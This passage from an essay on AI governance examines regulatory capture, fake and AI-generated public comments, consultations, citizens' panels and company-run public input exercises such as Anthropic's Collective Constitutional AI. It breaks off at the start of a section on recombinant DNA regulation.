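Money and jobs give officials a personal reason to favour an industry. A company can donate to a legislator's campaign, as AI companies and investors now do on a large scale, or hire the people who wrote the rules. Two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister who helped found the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption for it in the EU's AI Act. Threats can have the same effect, since an official who wants to protect the public may hold back if a company is likely to sue.

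Officials can also come to share an industry's outlook without gaining anything from it, which scholars call cultural capture. A regulator who meets every week with engineers from AI companies, and seldom with anyone else, may adopt their view of which risks are realistic. Status plays a part too. One expert told Wei and colleagues that politicians like to be close to "the cool tech CEO", and another said that executives dismiss outside critics as people who don't understand how AI works.

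Cultural capture is very hard to prove. Officials may be unaware of it, and they may agree with the industry because the industry is right. Carpenter and Moss apply the same test to it as to other forms of capture, so a change in the climate of opinion counts only if it harms the public and firms set out to produce it for their own benefit.

The third route is control of information. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how this works in American rulemaking, mainly using the example of pollution rules. An agency must consider everything that people submit, and nothing limits how much they send. Well-funded groups send letters, studies, comments and petitions, and follow up with meetings and phone calls. As the file grows, groups with less money can no longer afford to read it, and they drop out. The agency then hears detailed objections from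 one side only, and the rule shifts towards that side.

Officials who are honest and determined to resist influence can still produce a lopsided rule. Wagner argues that this can happen even when no one tries to manipulate the process, because every participant has an incentive to submit too much information rather than too little. By Carpenter and Moss's definition, such a rule would not be captured, since no firm intended the bias. The harm to the public could be just as great, but investigating the firms would not prevent it. Wagner proposes that courts defer more readily to an agency when a balanced range of groups has engaged vigorously with its rule. This would give agencies a practical reason to worry when one side stops participating.

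AI companies can also gain by withholding information. In nine of the interviews by Wei and colleagues, experts identified this sort of information management as important. They complained, for instance, that companies disclosed little about their training data. An official who depends on a company for basic facts about its product is in a weak position to question the company's account of the risks.

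### Why the firms act and the households do not

The American economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group often defeats a much larger one whose members have more to lose in total. Suppose a proposed rule would give five firms $200 million each and cost 100 million households $20 each:

Gain to firms: 5 × $200 million = $1 billion

Loss to households: 100 million × $20 = $2 billion

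Net effect: a loss of $1 billion

Suppose a $10 million lobbying campaign would raise the rule's chance of passing by 20 percentage points. For one firm, that is worth 20% of $200 million, or $40 million. The firm would gain from funding the campaign even if the other four contributed nothing.

A household would save at most $20 if the rule failed, and it values the hour needed to write to its legislator at $15. The letter is worth writing only if it reduces the rule's chance of passing by at least 75 percentage points. A reduction of one in a million would be worth at most 0.002 cents to the household.

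If each household gave 50 cents to a campaign against the rule to avoid losing $20, together they would raise $50 million, five times the firms' budget. But if any one household keeps its 50 cents, the campaign still has $49,999,999.50 and the result is the same. If most households reason this way, the campaign never gets its money. Rational ignorance explains why many households would never hear of the rule, but Olson's argument applies even to those who know exactly what it will cost them.

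A legislator in this situation would consider which voters were likely to react. In 1976, the economist Sam Peltzman extended Stigler's theory by assuming that regulators seek support from consumers as well as industry, so they rarely give either side everything. Suppose a legislator represents 300,000 voters and the firms' help would be worth 3,000 votes at the next election. If 0.5% of voters follow the issue closely enough to vote against anyone who supports the rule, the legislator loses 1,500 votes by backing it, for a net gain of 1,500. If 2% do, the legislator loses 6,000 votes, for a net loss of 3,000, even though the rule still costs each household $20.

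This is the clearest reason to expect disengagement to make capture more likely. In the example, the effect also has a threshold. Once more than 1% of these voters are watching, the legislator has reason to oppose the rule, and further engagement adds little.

Olson's logic doesn't account for everything. The United States passed major environmental and consumer laws in the 1960s and 1970s against strong business opposition, even though the benefits were spread across the whole population. One explanation is altruism, which can also make voting worthwhile. A letter with a one-in-a-million chance of stopping the rule is worth $1,000 to someone who counts everybody's gains and losses equally. Such people start campaign groups and donate to them. Firms also oppose one another. If the rule helped five large AI companies by shutting out their smaller rivals, those rivals would have a strong reason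 to fight it, and households would benefit without doing anything.

### Quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper tested a related idea in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), which compares how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulate the control of companies. The central question was how easily an outsider could buy a company against its managers' wishes. The four countries ended up with very different rules, but Culpepper found that each country adopted the rules that the managers of its large firms preferred. Neither the parties in power nor alliances between interest groups explained the differences.

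Culpepper attributes this to the low salience of takeover law. Few voters care about it, so politicians gain nothing by mastering it and newspapers have little reason to assign a reporter. Managers then benefit from their strong capacity to lobby and from the willingness of legislators and journalists to defer to their expertise. Culpepper considers these advantages more important than campaign donations.

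One example is the Peters Committee of 1997, a Dutch committee on corporate governance. According to *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of Culpepper's book, a former chief executive chaired the committee. Pension funds, the Amsterdam stock exchange and companies that issue shares had seats, but trade unions did not. Dutch companies largely ignored the committee's forty voluntary recommendations. Scholars of corporate finance treat it as a textbook failure of self-regulation, but it was a success for the managers because they kept their defences against hostile takeovers, which was their priority.

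Business loses this advantage when an issue becomes "noisy". After the American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, the public learned that accounting firms had conflicts of interest when auditing their clients. Reporters had a reason to learn the details, politicians competed to offer solutions, and the accountants could no longer settle the rules in private. Culpepper found a similar change when executive pay became a public controversy.

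The comparison across four countries is good evidence that managers do well when nobody else is paying attention. The evidence that public attention causes them to lose is weaker, because an issue like auditing usually attracts attention through a scandal. After Enron, accounting firms faced an angry public, but they had also lost their reputation for expertise, which might have weakened them with legislators even if voters had never noticed the scandal.

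AI policy has involved both noisy and quiet politics. Votes on data centres attract a lot of public attention, while the standards committees that decide how to test a model's accuracy attract very little. The Senate's rejection of the moratorium on state AI laws does not fit well with the theory that business tends to win when politics is quiet, because large technology companies lost to other organised groups while few voters were watching. Quiet politics seems to favour whoever is organised, which is usually but not always business. Public attention has not guaranteed the public a victory either, since Congress passed no general AI safety law in 2026 even as concern about AI rose.

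### Industry influence on AI policy

The interviews by Wei and colleagues are an early attempt to find out how AI companies try to influence American policy. The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities, think tanks and campaign groups, mostly in the United States. They showed the experts a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most:

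| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it as important |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by framing regulation as a way to lose a race with China | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing what information officials receive | 9 |
| Social or intellectual status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |
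| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Overloading officials with information | 1 |

Most of the experts did not think US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, although many worried about how much influence the industry had. Their main fear was corrosive capture, in which industry influence leaves regulation weak or absent. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors.

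Who can set the agenda depends heavily on who else is in the discussion. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue over technical details, where they know far more than anyone else. A think-tank researcher in Europe or a parents' group in Ohio can have a view on whether schools should use AI, but not on the wording of a computing threshold. Turning a political question into a technical one therefore keeps such people out of the discussion, even if no one formally excludes them.

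The table records what a small number of experts considered important, not how much each channel changed policy. The researchers chose not to approach anyone who then worked for a company developing general-purpose models, so the industry's account is missing. The interviews took place before the states passed most of their current laws and before the federal fight over pre-emption, so the low figure for donations in particular may be out of date.

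*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 patterns of capture and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles about the EU's AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. One of the most common patterns was the argument that regulation stifles innovation. The paper is useful evidence of what companies and their allies say and do, but few of the instances could pass Carpenter and Moss's tests for capture. Arguing that regulation harms innovation is lobbying, and it becomes capture only if it leads to worse policy. The argument may also sometimes be true.

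The most direct evidence on information capture comes from public comments to federal agencies. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. They used language models to extract every source that the commenters cited, then compared types of commenter, allowing for the length of each comment and for organisations that commented repeatedly. If businesses were overwhelming agencies with evidence, their comments should have contained the most. They contained less than those of any other kind of organisation:

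| Type of commenter | Relative to business | Expected citations in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |

Businesses mostly cited websites, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did. Businesses were not unusually likely to cite their own work. Tran and colleagues found that a few organisations of several types did much of the self-citing, with 38 of the 779 commenters accounting for 55% of all self-citations.

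These results count against the simple claim that AI companies overwhelm regulators with research, and they are consistent with the experts' views, since only one expert mentioned overload. They do not rule out Wagner's theory, which concerns the volume of material, because comparing comments of equal length removes differences in volume. A company can also submit pages of its own technical data without citing anything. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate that businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms describe their experience while their associations supply the legal argument.

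Comments are only the public part of the process. A company that has explained its position in a private meeting has less need to document it in writing. Industry employed 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023, according to a count by the campaign group Public Citizen that Wei and colleagues cite. Many of the 40 proceedings have not led to a rule, so Tran and colleagues could not test whether commenters who cited more evidence had more influence.

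The study started with 13,698 comments and excluded 10,452 that were shorter than two pages. Individuals wrote about 80% of the excluded comments, and most of the rest were form letters. Excluding them makes sense in a study of evidence, but it means the remaining comments come mainly from organisations. Thousands of people did respond to the government about AI, but most wrote only a paragraph or two, and an official looking for data would have found little in their comments.

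### Whether belief in capture makes people give up

Capture could also cause disengagement. Carpenter and Moss write that the widespread belief in capture weakens trust in government and encourages fatalism, and they note that public trust in the federal government had fallen below 20%. But they do not test the claim. Wars, scandals and recessions during the forty-year decline could also have reduced trust, and people who distrust the government may still vote against it.

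Theories of political withdrawal imply opposite responses to regulatory capture. Someone with low external efficacy would take news of capture as confirmation that government doesn't respond to people like them, and would not participate. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse would instead expect suspicion of self-serving officials to draw people into politics.

Some of the best evidence comes from a field experiment in Mexico, although it concerns corruption, not capture. Before local elections in 2009, Alberto Chong and colleagues gave residents of randomly chosen areas leaflets describing how their local government had misspent public money. They reported in *Does Corruption Information Inspire the Fight or Quash the Hope?* (2015) that evidence of serious corruption reduced support for the governing party, but also reduced turnout and the number of votes for the challengers. Many people seem to have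 concluded that no party was worth voting for.

That result makes the discouraging effect credible, but it does not show that the effect applies to AI. Stealing public money is more blatant than weakening a rule, and voters in another country might trust the opposition more. In the United States, widespread distrust of technology companies coincided with overwhelming votes against data centres in November 2026. Those voters had a simple way to defeat a particular project, while Mexican voters faced several parties they distrusted and did not. There is little evidence that perceived capture makes people withdraw from decisions about AI, and the effect probably depends on whether they think any available action would work.

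People may also withdraw because they believe a captured agency is protecting them. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president against trying to abolish the new federal railway commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, although the supervision was almost entirely nominal, and that it would become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people". Carpenter and Moss warn that the letter shows only what one interested observer expected, not how the commission behaved. But the mechanism is plausible, and it would be harder to detect than withdrawal out of despair because contented people do not complain. An AI safety institute with an impressive name but no power could reassure the public for years.

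Wagner's account suggests a more mundane connection, in which groups leave because they cannot afford to continue. Each departure makes the agency more dependent on those who remain, so the next rule is likely to be more technical and more expensive to follow. Disengagement and industry influence can reinforce each other in this way without anyone changing their beliefs.

### Manufactured participation

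High participation doesn't prove that the public is engaged, because an organised interest can fake participation. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules. These rules prevented broadband companies from blocking or slowing down websites. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, an unusually large number for a technical rule.

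The New York attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the public comments on the Federal Communications Commission's 2017 proposal to repeal net neutrality were fake. Broadband companies spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal. The campaign hired marketing firms to recruit supporters with prizes and gift cards, but several of those firms submitted comments using the names and addresses of real people without their consent. The attorney general did not find that the broadband companies knew about the fraud. A 19-year-old student used software to submit another 7.7 million comments, supporting net neutrality, under invented names.

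The industry's campaign cost about 50 cents per comment. In Olson's terms, a few firms with a great deal at stake made it look as if millions of households supported them, for far less than persuading those households would have cost. Genuine opinion was probably very different. When Ryan Singel of Stanford University set aside form letters and duplicates, about 800,000 distinctive comments remained, and 99.7% of them opposed repeal. People who write their own comments are not a representative sample, but a majority that large is hard to dismiss.

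The FCC voted for repeal in December 2017. The fake comments probably did not decide the vote, because the commission's majority had favoured repeal from the start. They are therefore poor evidence of capture by Carpenter and Moss's third test, though strong evidence of an attempt to influence the result. Their main effect may have been to make the record useless as a guide to public opinion, which left the commissioners freer to do what they already wanted.

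AI makes such campaigns harder to detect. Investigators in 2017 could find many of the fake comments because the same sentences appeared repeatedly. Tran and colleagues used a similar method to remove form letters, discarding any two comments in a proceeding whose texts were more than 90% alike. This caught two letters about AI and copyright, from an artist and the owner of a small animation business, that were identical apart from a few details. Both writers may well have been sincere. A language model could have written a completely different letter for each of them, and could also write different letters for a million invented people.

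In June 2025 the board of southern California's regional air quality agency voted seven to five to reject rules to reduce pollution from gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 comments against them. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 that opponents had generated the comments through CiviClick, an advocacy platform that uses AI. When the agency's staff contacted some of the people named as senders, at least three said they had not written anything.

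Three denials do not show how many of the 20,000 comments were false, and a real person who asks an AI system to write a letter has still taken part. No one can show that the comments changed the two votes that would have reversed the result. But the case is more worrying than the FCC's in one respect, because what looks like widespread public anger could matter more when a board is closely divided.

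An agency can protect itself from fake comments by ignoring the number of comments and considering only their content. This defeats the crudest fakes, but it also favours organisations that can afford lawyers and researchers, and gives little weight to a person who can only say that a rule would hurt them. Checking identities would keep the number of comments meaningful, but it would also make commenting more trouble and put off some real people.

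## What consultations and citizens' panels change

An authority that manages to remove every fake comment still has to decide what to do with the real ones. People who accept an invitation to take part have influence only if the decision turns out differently because of them, and that depends a great deal on how the authority or company set up the exercise. The three main forms work as follows:

| | Written consultation | Citizens' panel | Company exercise |
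|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question | The agency or ministry | The sponsor, though participants often choose the issues within it | The company |
| Who takes part | Anyone who hears about it and writes in | A few dozen people drawn by lot from volunteers | People whom the company or a survey firm recruits |
| What they produce | A file of comments | A list of recommendations | Votes, ratings or proposed rules |
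| Who must respond | An American agency, if it is making a binding rule; often nobody otherwise | Nobody, unless the sponsor or a government has promised to | Nobody |

### Written consultations on AI

A written consultation begins with a document, such as a draft rule or a list of questions, and a deadline for comments. When an American agency makes a binding rule, it must respond to significant comments, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026). A court can overturn the rule if the agency disregarded them. Governments also invite comments on reports and strategies, but they usually have no duty to respond to those.

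Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared three AI consultations of this looser kind:

| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How to support responsible AI | Whether developers should publish the weights of powerful models | A draft roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI |
| Open for | Two months in 2023 | Five weeks in 2024 | Nine days in 2024 |
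| Responses | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals (36% of published responses) | Individuals (74%) | Academics (58%) |

The consultations drew roughly one response for every 52,000 Australians, 700,000 Colombians and one million Americans. None of the governments advertised widely. Colombia's science ministry first mentioned the consultation on social media five days before it closed, and one respondent had trouble finding the draft. The American agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Australia made the most effort, with roundtables and an online town hall that 345 people attended. Australia's consultation overlapped with the official report on Robodebt, a scheme in which the government used an automated system to unlawfully demand repayment of welfare benefits. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the scandal may have made people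 more eager to respond.

The Australian government also gave the fullest reply, a January 2024 report that connected people's concerns to planned measures, including a temporary expert group to advise on AI guardrails. The American official in charge said his agency had listened, but its report did not show how the comments had influenced it. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after the consultation closed, which left three full working days to consider the responses. The ministry told the researchers it had incorporated relevant contributions, but the roadmap kept the draft's structure and content and did not identify any changes.

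Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was really responsive. This seems a little harsh on Australia, where consultation changed who advised the government, though not what the law required. The government proposed mandatory guardrails in September 2024 but dropped them in its National AI Plan of December 2025.

The lack of explanation is a more serious problem than the small number of responses. A consultation is not a vote, so 73 good comments could improve a roadmap. But unless officials say what they changed and why, nobody else can tell whether a comment persuaded them or they had already made up their minds. The lack of explanation also limits the research, because Aaronson and Moreno would have missed any change officials made without announcing it.

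### How often comments change a rule

The evidence on binding American rules is better, because agencies have to publish both the proposed and final text and explain their decisions. In *Hearing, not heeding* (2026), Alexander Love compared the comments that agencies cited with changes in the binding text of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. About two-thirds of the citations came with no responsive change, according to Fan and Yao's *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026). Agencies often cited comments they were rejecting, particularly those from wealthy groups. Love's explanation, as Tran and colleagues summarise it, is that agencies want a record that will survive a legal challenge while keeping their freedom over policy.

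A citation therefore shows that an agency noticed a comment, not that the comment persuaded it. But the two-thirds figure doesn't mean that two-thirds of the people cited failed, since anyone who supported the draft got what they wanted if it stayed the same.

Other studies suggest broadly similar rates of success. *DOCKET* (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 comments, each matched to a provision in the proposed and final versions of a rule. The agency borrowed the comment's wording in 14% of cases, addressed the concern in its own words in another 16%, and rejected the suggestion in 35%. The remaining 35% showed no evidence of influence. A human checker confirmed 80% of the cases of borrowed wording. *When Will They Listen?* looked at rules with large economic effects and found changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify the language succeeded more than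 half the time, significantly more often than requests to change the policy.

All these figures may overstate the influence of comments, because agencies also change their drafts for other reasons. Fan and Yao tested this by splitting rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) into 12,243 requirements, such as deadlines and reporting duties. Commenters had addressed only 5.6% of them. The agency revised 69% of the requirements that at least five commenters had addressed, but it also revised 51.5% of the rest. Even if comments caused the entire difference, they would explain only about a quarter of the revisions to the most discussed requirements (17.5 ÷ 69). When Fan and Yao compared requirements within the same rulemaking, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Whether commenters supported or opposed a requirement also made no clear difference. Private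 meetings, lobbying before the draft appears and review by the White House can all change a rule without showing up in the comments.

Comments seem to work best as a source of information. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who valued data and technical recommendations. They also cite earlier research that found little measurable influence from mass comment campaigns. This gives people with specialist knowledge a reason to comment, but not people who only want to add their names to one side.

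A government can also skip public consultation. In *Access Denied*, Minovi and Choiniere (2025) found that six American science agencies bypassed public comment on 182 of the roughly 600 final rules (30%) they issued in the first six months of President Trump's second term. Minovi and Choiniere's employer, the Union of Concerned Scientists, campaigns against the administration's policies. Some of the 182 rules may have been lawful, since the law allows narrow exceptions. But suing afterwards is an imperfect remedy because, as the Harvard programme points out, an unlawful rule can have lasting effects before a court strikes it down, for example by giving an industry longer to comply.

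### Consensus conferences and "GM Nation?"

A citizens' panel is meant to avoid the main weakness of an open consultation, that the people who respond choose themselves. The Danish Board of Technology, a public body that advised parliament, developed an influential early version, the consensus conference, in 1987. The Board picked a topic, usually one that parliament was about to consider, and recruited around 15 people with no special knowledge of it. The participants spent two weekends reading and preparing questions, and they helped choose the experts who would answer them. They questioned the experts at a public conference lasting several days, then wrote a report for politicians and the press.

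Parliament did not have to respond, but it sometimes acted. After the first conference, on gene technology in industry and farming, it left genetic engineering of animals out of the first national biotechnology research programme, as the panel had wanted. After a 1989 conference on irradiated food, it decided to allow irradiation only for dried spices. These decisions matched the panels' advice unusually clearly, but that does not prove the panels caused them, because many Danes and their politicians already had doubts about both technologies. The arrangement also depended on political goodwill. The government withdrew the Board's public funding in 2011, and the Board became a private foundation.

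Britain tried something much larger in 2003, before deciding whether to allow commercial planting of genetically modified (GM) crops. The government paid for a national debate called "GM Nation?", appointed an independent board to run it and promised a written reply. The board held workshops with ordinary people to find out which issues they wanted to discuss. Then, over six weeks that summer, it collected about 37,000 questionnaires, and people around the country held more than 600 meetings.

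More than half of those who returned a questionnaire never wanted GM crops in Britain. But anyone could fill one in, so the board also recruited 77 people who had not been involved in the issue and had them meet twice, with time to learn more in between. They began with less definite views than the questionnaire respondents and became more worried about the risks as they learned, although they also accepted some possible benefits. A separate academic survey found that 36% of the public opposed GM food, 13% supported it, and most of the rest were neutral. The open debate had exaggerated the strength of public opposition, although opponents did outnumber supporters.

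The government replied in March 2004. It rejected a general ban, approved one type of GM maize subject to conditions, and refused to allow GM beet and oilseed rape to be grown as they had been in its field trials. Those trials explain the decisions better than the debate does. They had found that growing the beet and rape harmed farmland wildlife and that growing the maize did not. Ministers divided the crops the same way, although the public had been wary of all of them. The debate probably had more effect on the conditions, since ministers promised to consult on keeping GM and ordinary crops apart and on compensating farmers whose crops were contaminated. Within weeks the maize's maker, Bayer, abandoned it, saying the conditions made it uneconomic.

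Opponents of GM crops got most of what they wanted, but largely for reasons that had little to do with the consultation. The government's written reply was still valuable because it let people compare what they had asked for with what ministers did.

### Citizens' panels on AI

A panel in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025 shows how a modern version works. The AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how the organisers chose the members. They sent letters to 7,000 randomly selected people, of whom 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 said they were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers drew 40 members from this last group, adjusting each volunteer's chance of selection so that the panel would resemble the population in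 age, sex, education and political views.

Only 2.5% of the people who received a letter volunteered, so there was still much self-selection possible despite the random invitation. Among those who answered the questionnaire, 44% had a university-level education, compared with 49% of the volunteers. The weighted draw brought this down to 37.5% on the panel, but it could not correct for characteristics the organisers did not measure, such as confidence or a strong interest in AI. The members were also regular voters, which suggests the panel attracted people who were already politically active.

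The members spent the first day learning about AI, then chose five issues and wrote 20 proposals. They called for a federal AI office, long-term research funding, help for people changing careers, labels that identify work made by humans, and limits on AI systems that make decisions on their own. The funding proposal would benefit institutions like EPFL, the host. This does not show that EPFL steered the panel, but a sponsor with nothing to gain would not have raised that doubt.

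EPFL published the proposals in February 2026. The university can publicise them but cannot set up a federal office or change labour law, and the Swiss government had not promised the organisers a response. The members could only "hope that they will be well received".

Government sponsorship does not guarantee that a citizens' panel will have influence. In early 2024, Belgium gathered 60 randomly selected citizens to discuss AI while it held the rotating presidency of the EU Council. They finished in April, a month after the European Parliament approved the AI Act, so they were too late to affect Europe's main law on AI.

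Ireland would be a more promising place to try, because its politicians have put panels' recommendations to a vote. When the Irish parliament set up a citizens' assembly in 2016, it committed the government to respond to every recommendation. The assembly recommended removing the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters did so in 2018. A parliamentary committee has recommended a similar assembly on AI and digital technology. This was one of 85 recommendations in its first interim report (SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*), and the committee repeated it in its second report, in June 2026 (Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). In Britain, the report described in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls for a permanent assembly.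 A permanent body would be better able to follow up its own advice than a panel of 40 people that disbands after two weekends.

### Exercises run by AI companies

AI companies have also asked the public how chatbots should behave. Anthropic ran Collective Constitutional AI, its experiment with publicly written principles, in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation. It worked in five steps:

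1. A survey firm recruited about 1,000 American adults who had some familiarity with AI and roughly matched the population in age, sex, income and region.
2. On an online platform called Polis, they voted on short rules for a chatbot and could add their own. The organisers supplied 21 rules to start with. The participants wrote 1,127 more statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. The organisers removed statements that were irrelevant, duplicated or impossible to carry out, then kept those with broad support.
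4. They combined and reworded these into a "constitution" of 75 principles.
5. Anthropic trained a small model on the constitution. In this method, an AI system compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better, and the developers then train the model towards the preferred answers.

In the third step, broad support did not simply mean a majority. Polis sorts people into groups that vote alike, and in this case it found two. The organisers ranked each statement by multiplying the shares of the groups that agreed with it:

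Score = share of group A in favour × share of group B in favour

Suppose group A has 800 members and group B has 200. One rule has the support of 90% of A and 40% of B, so 80% of all participants support it, but its score is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Another has the support of 70% of each group and scores 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The second rule ranks higher although fewer people support it.

Adopting only principles with broad agreement protects a minority from being outvoted, but it also leaves out most disputed questions. For instance, the participants disagreed about whether an AI system should put the common good above individual liberty, so neither view entered the constitution. A clear answer to that question would have constrained the company far more than a principle nearly everyone accepts.

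About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the chatbot accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic compared a model trained on the public's constitution with one trained on the company's. The two models did about equally well in tests of language understanding and mathematics, people found them equally helpful and harmless, and their political leanings were similar. The public's model showed less bias in all nine social categories that the researchers tested, including age, race and disability. The results are good evidence that a company can use public input without making its model worse. But since the two models behaved similarly, the public's choices seem to have made only a modest difference.

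When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said that it had adopted one of those choices, a principle on respect for disability rights, and credited the experiment. It did not adopt the public's constitution as a whole. Anthropic's own staff wrote the much longer constitution that it published in January 2026, with comments from outside experts but no public vote.

In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways for the public to influence AI systems, and said the results would not be binding. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people from different countries to judge sample answers from a chatbot, and compared their judgements with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The two mostly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI changed some passages of the Model Spec and declined to change others. Meta held a larger exercise in late 2023,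 in which about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave.

None of these companies gave participants a right to a response, let alone a veto. OpenAI's survey was more consequential than its early grants because it led to changes in a document that governs the company's products. But OpenAI chose which disagreements to act on, and both OpenAI and Anthropic still write the final text themselves.

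### When participation leaves only a record

Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, argue that public bodies have become good at documenting participation without letting it limit what they do. An agency has to show that it consulted people, so it decides in advance what to record, such as the number of meetings and the topics raised. A request to protect certain data fits these categories, but a demand not to use the system at all often doesn't, so officials leave it out of the record or record it as one more "concern". Pandey and Saxena call this the legibility trap and say it can happen even when every official acts in good faith.

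One study examined 22 documents about three American cases. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the child welfare department introduced a tool in 2016 that scores families when somebody reports suspected mistreatment. The county said community engagement had been a priority and mentioned six meetings, but the participants its documents describe were mainly staff, service providers, advocates, funders and a judge. None of the documents mentions affected families as participants. In separate conversations with researchers, such families raised a more basic objection, that the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger to children. The official documents discuss the tool's accuracy and its racial disparities, but not that objection.

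Detroit's police signed a facial recognition contract in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. By 2020, a coalition of civil rights groups was opposing it at council hearings. Tawana Petty, one of the organisers, told the council that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council extended the contract anyway. In 2021 it passed an ordinance requiring a hearing and a vote before the city acquires new surveillance technology, but it exempts urgent circumstances, which the police can define.

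Oakland, California, partly escaped the trap. Its residents had campaigned against a planned surveillance centre, and in 2016 the city set up a Privacy Advisory Commission of volunteers from outside the police. Under a later ordinance, the council can approve surveillance technology only after considering the commission's recommendation and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena identify four conditions that made the difference:

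- The city wrote the power to refuse into law before any particular proposal came up.
- The commission was legally independent of the police.
- The police had to justify the technology, so residents did not have to prove that it was harmful.
- The police had to report on its use every year.

The scheme still had serious weaknesses. The nine commissioners had no full-time staff, and a 2021 lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney of withholding documents the commissioners had requested. The commission is also only advisory, so the council can approve a technology that the commission opposes. But it has had a visible effect. In 2019, with the commission's support, Oakland banned its own departments from using facial recognition, which Detroit kept.

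The study shows how officials describe participation better than it shows what participation changed. Pandey and Saxena chose three contrasting cases and interpreted the language of the documents, so their results do not show how common the trap is. Their main source for the Detroit hearing is a public radio report, not a full record of the council's debate. Losing a vote is also different from having one's objection filtered out, because an elected politician can hear an argument and reject it. A councillor who spoke in favour of the contract said that victims of crime wanted the police to have every available tool, though Petty's supporters may think that this missed her point.

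Consultation without consequences may also lead people to withdraw. After years of campaigning, Petty described herself as "beyond exhausted". Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD finding that only 32% of people in member countries thought their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026) warns that exercises held mainly to meet a legal requirement make people sceptical. It cites another OECD finding that 69% of people who felt they had a say trusted their government, compared with 22% of those who felt they did not. This gap is what one would expect if empty consultations lowered external efficacy, but it does not prove that being heard creates trust, since people who already trust the government may be more inclined to think that it listens.

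### Design features that go with influence

Participation has had more effect where the authority had not yet committed itself. Danish panels met while parliament could still change a research programme, and Oakland's law requires a review before a purchase. Detroit's residents, by contrast, were arguing against a contract already three years old, and Belgium's panel finished after the vote on the AI Act.

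The body that receives the advice also needs the power to act on it, so the Danish and Irish parliaments were better recipients than a university. A promise to respond helps too, but Love's results show that American agencies can meet a legal duty to answer comments without changing anything. Oakland's rule is stronger because the council cannot lawfully approve the technology until it has considered the commission's advice. Someone must then be able to check that officials comply, and nine unpaid volunteers were too few to do this.

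A specific question makes influence easier to achieve and trace. Parliament can accept or reject irradiated food, and a city can ban facial recognition, but nobody can say exactly when a government has complied with a request to use AI responsibly. The question must also allow people to say no. Anthropic's participants could help write a chatbot's rules, but they could not have used Polis to stop the company from building it.

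These features may partly result from influence as well as cause it. Oakland's council passed a strong ordinance after residents had organised against surveillance for years, so it might have listened to them even without the ordinance. Pandey and Saxena believe other cities could copy the four conditions without repeating that history, but they did not test this in their study. Detroit's exception for urgent circumstances shows how easily a city can weaken the model. The problem is greater with AI companies, which can redesign or end their exercises whenever they like. Participants would have rights comparable to those in Oakland only if a law or binding contract required the company to consult them before acting.

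## What votes, protests and local refusals have changed

People who are not invited to take part, or who think the invitation is worthless, can still march, strike, sue or force a vote. Such pressure has sometimes changed the course of a technology but has often failed. Three cases from the 1970s help explain why.

### Cambridge and recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them feared creating a new disease. Leading researchers called for a voluntary pause on the riskiest experiments, then met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to agree on precautions. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that ranked laboratories from P1 to P4 by how securely they contained microbes. The guidelines bound only researchers with NIH funding.

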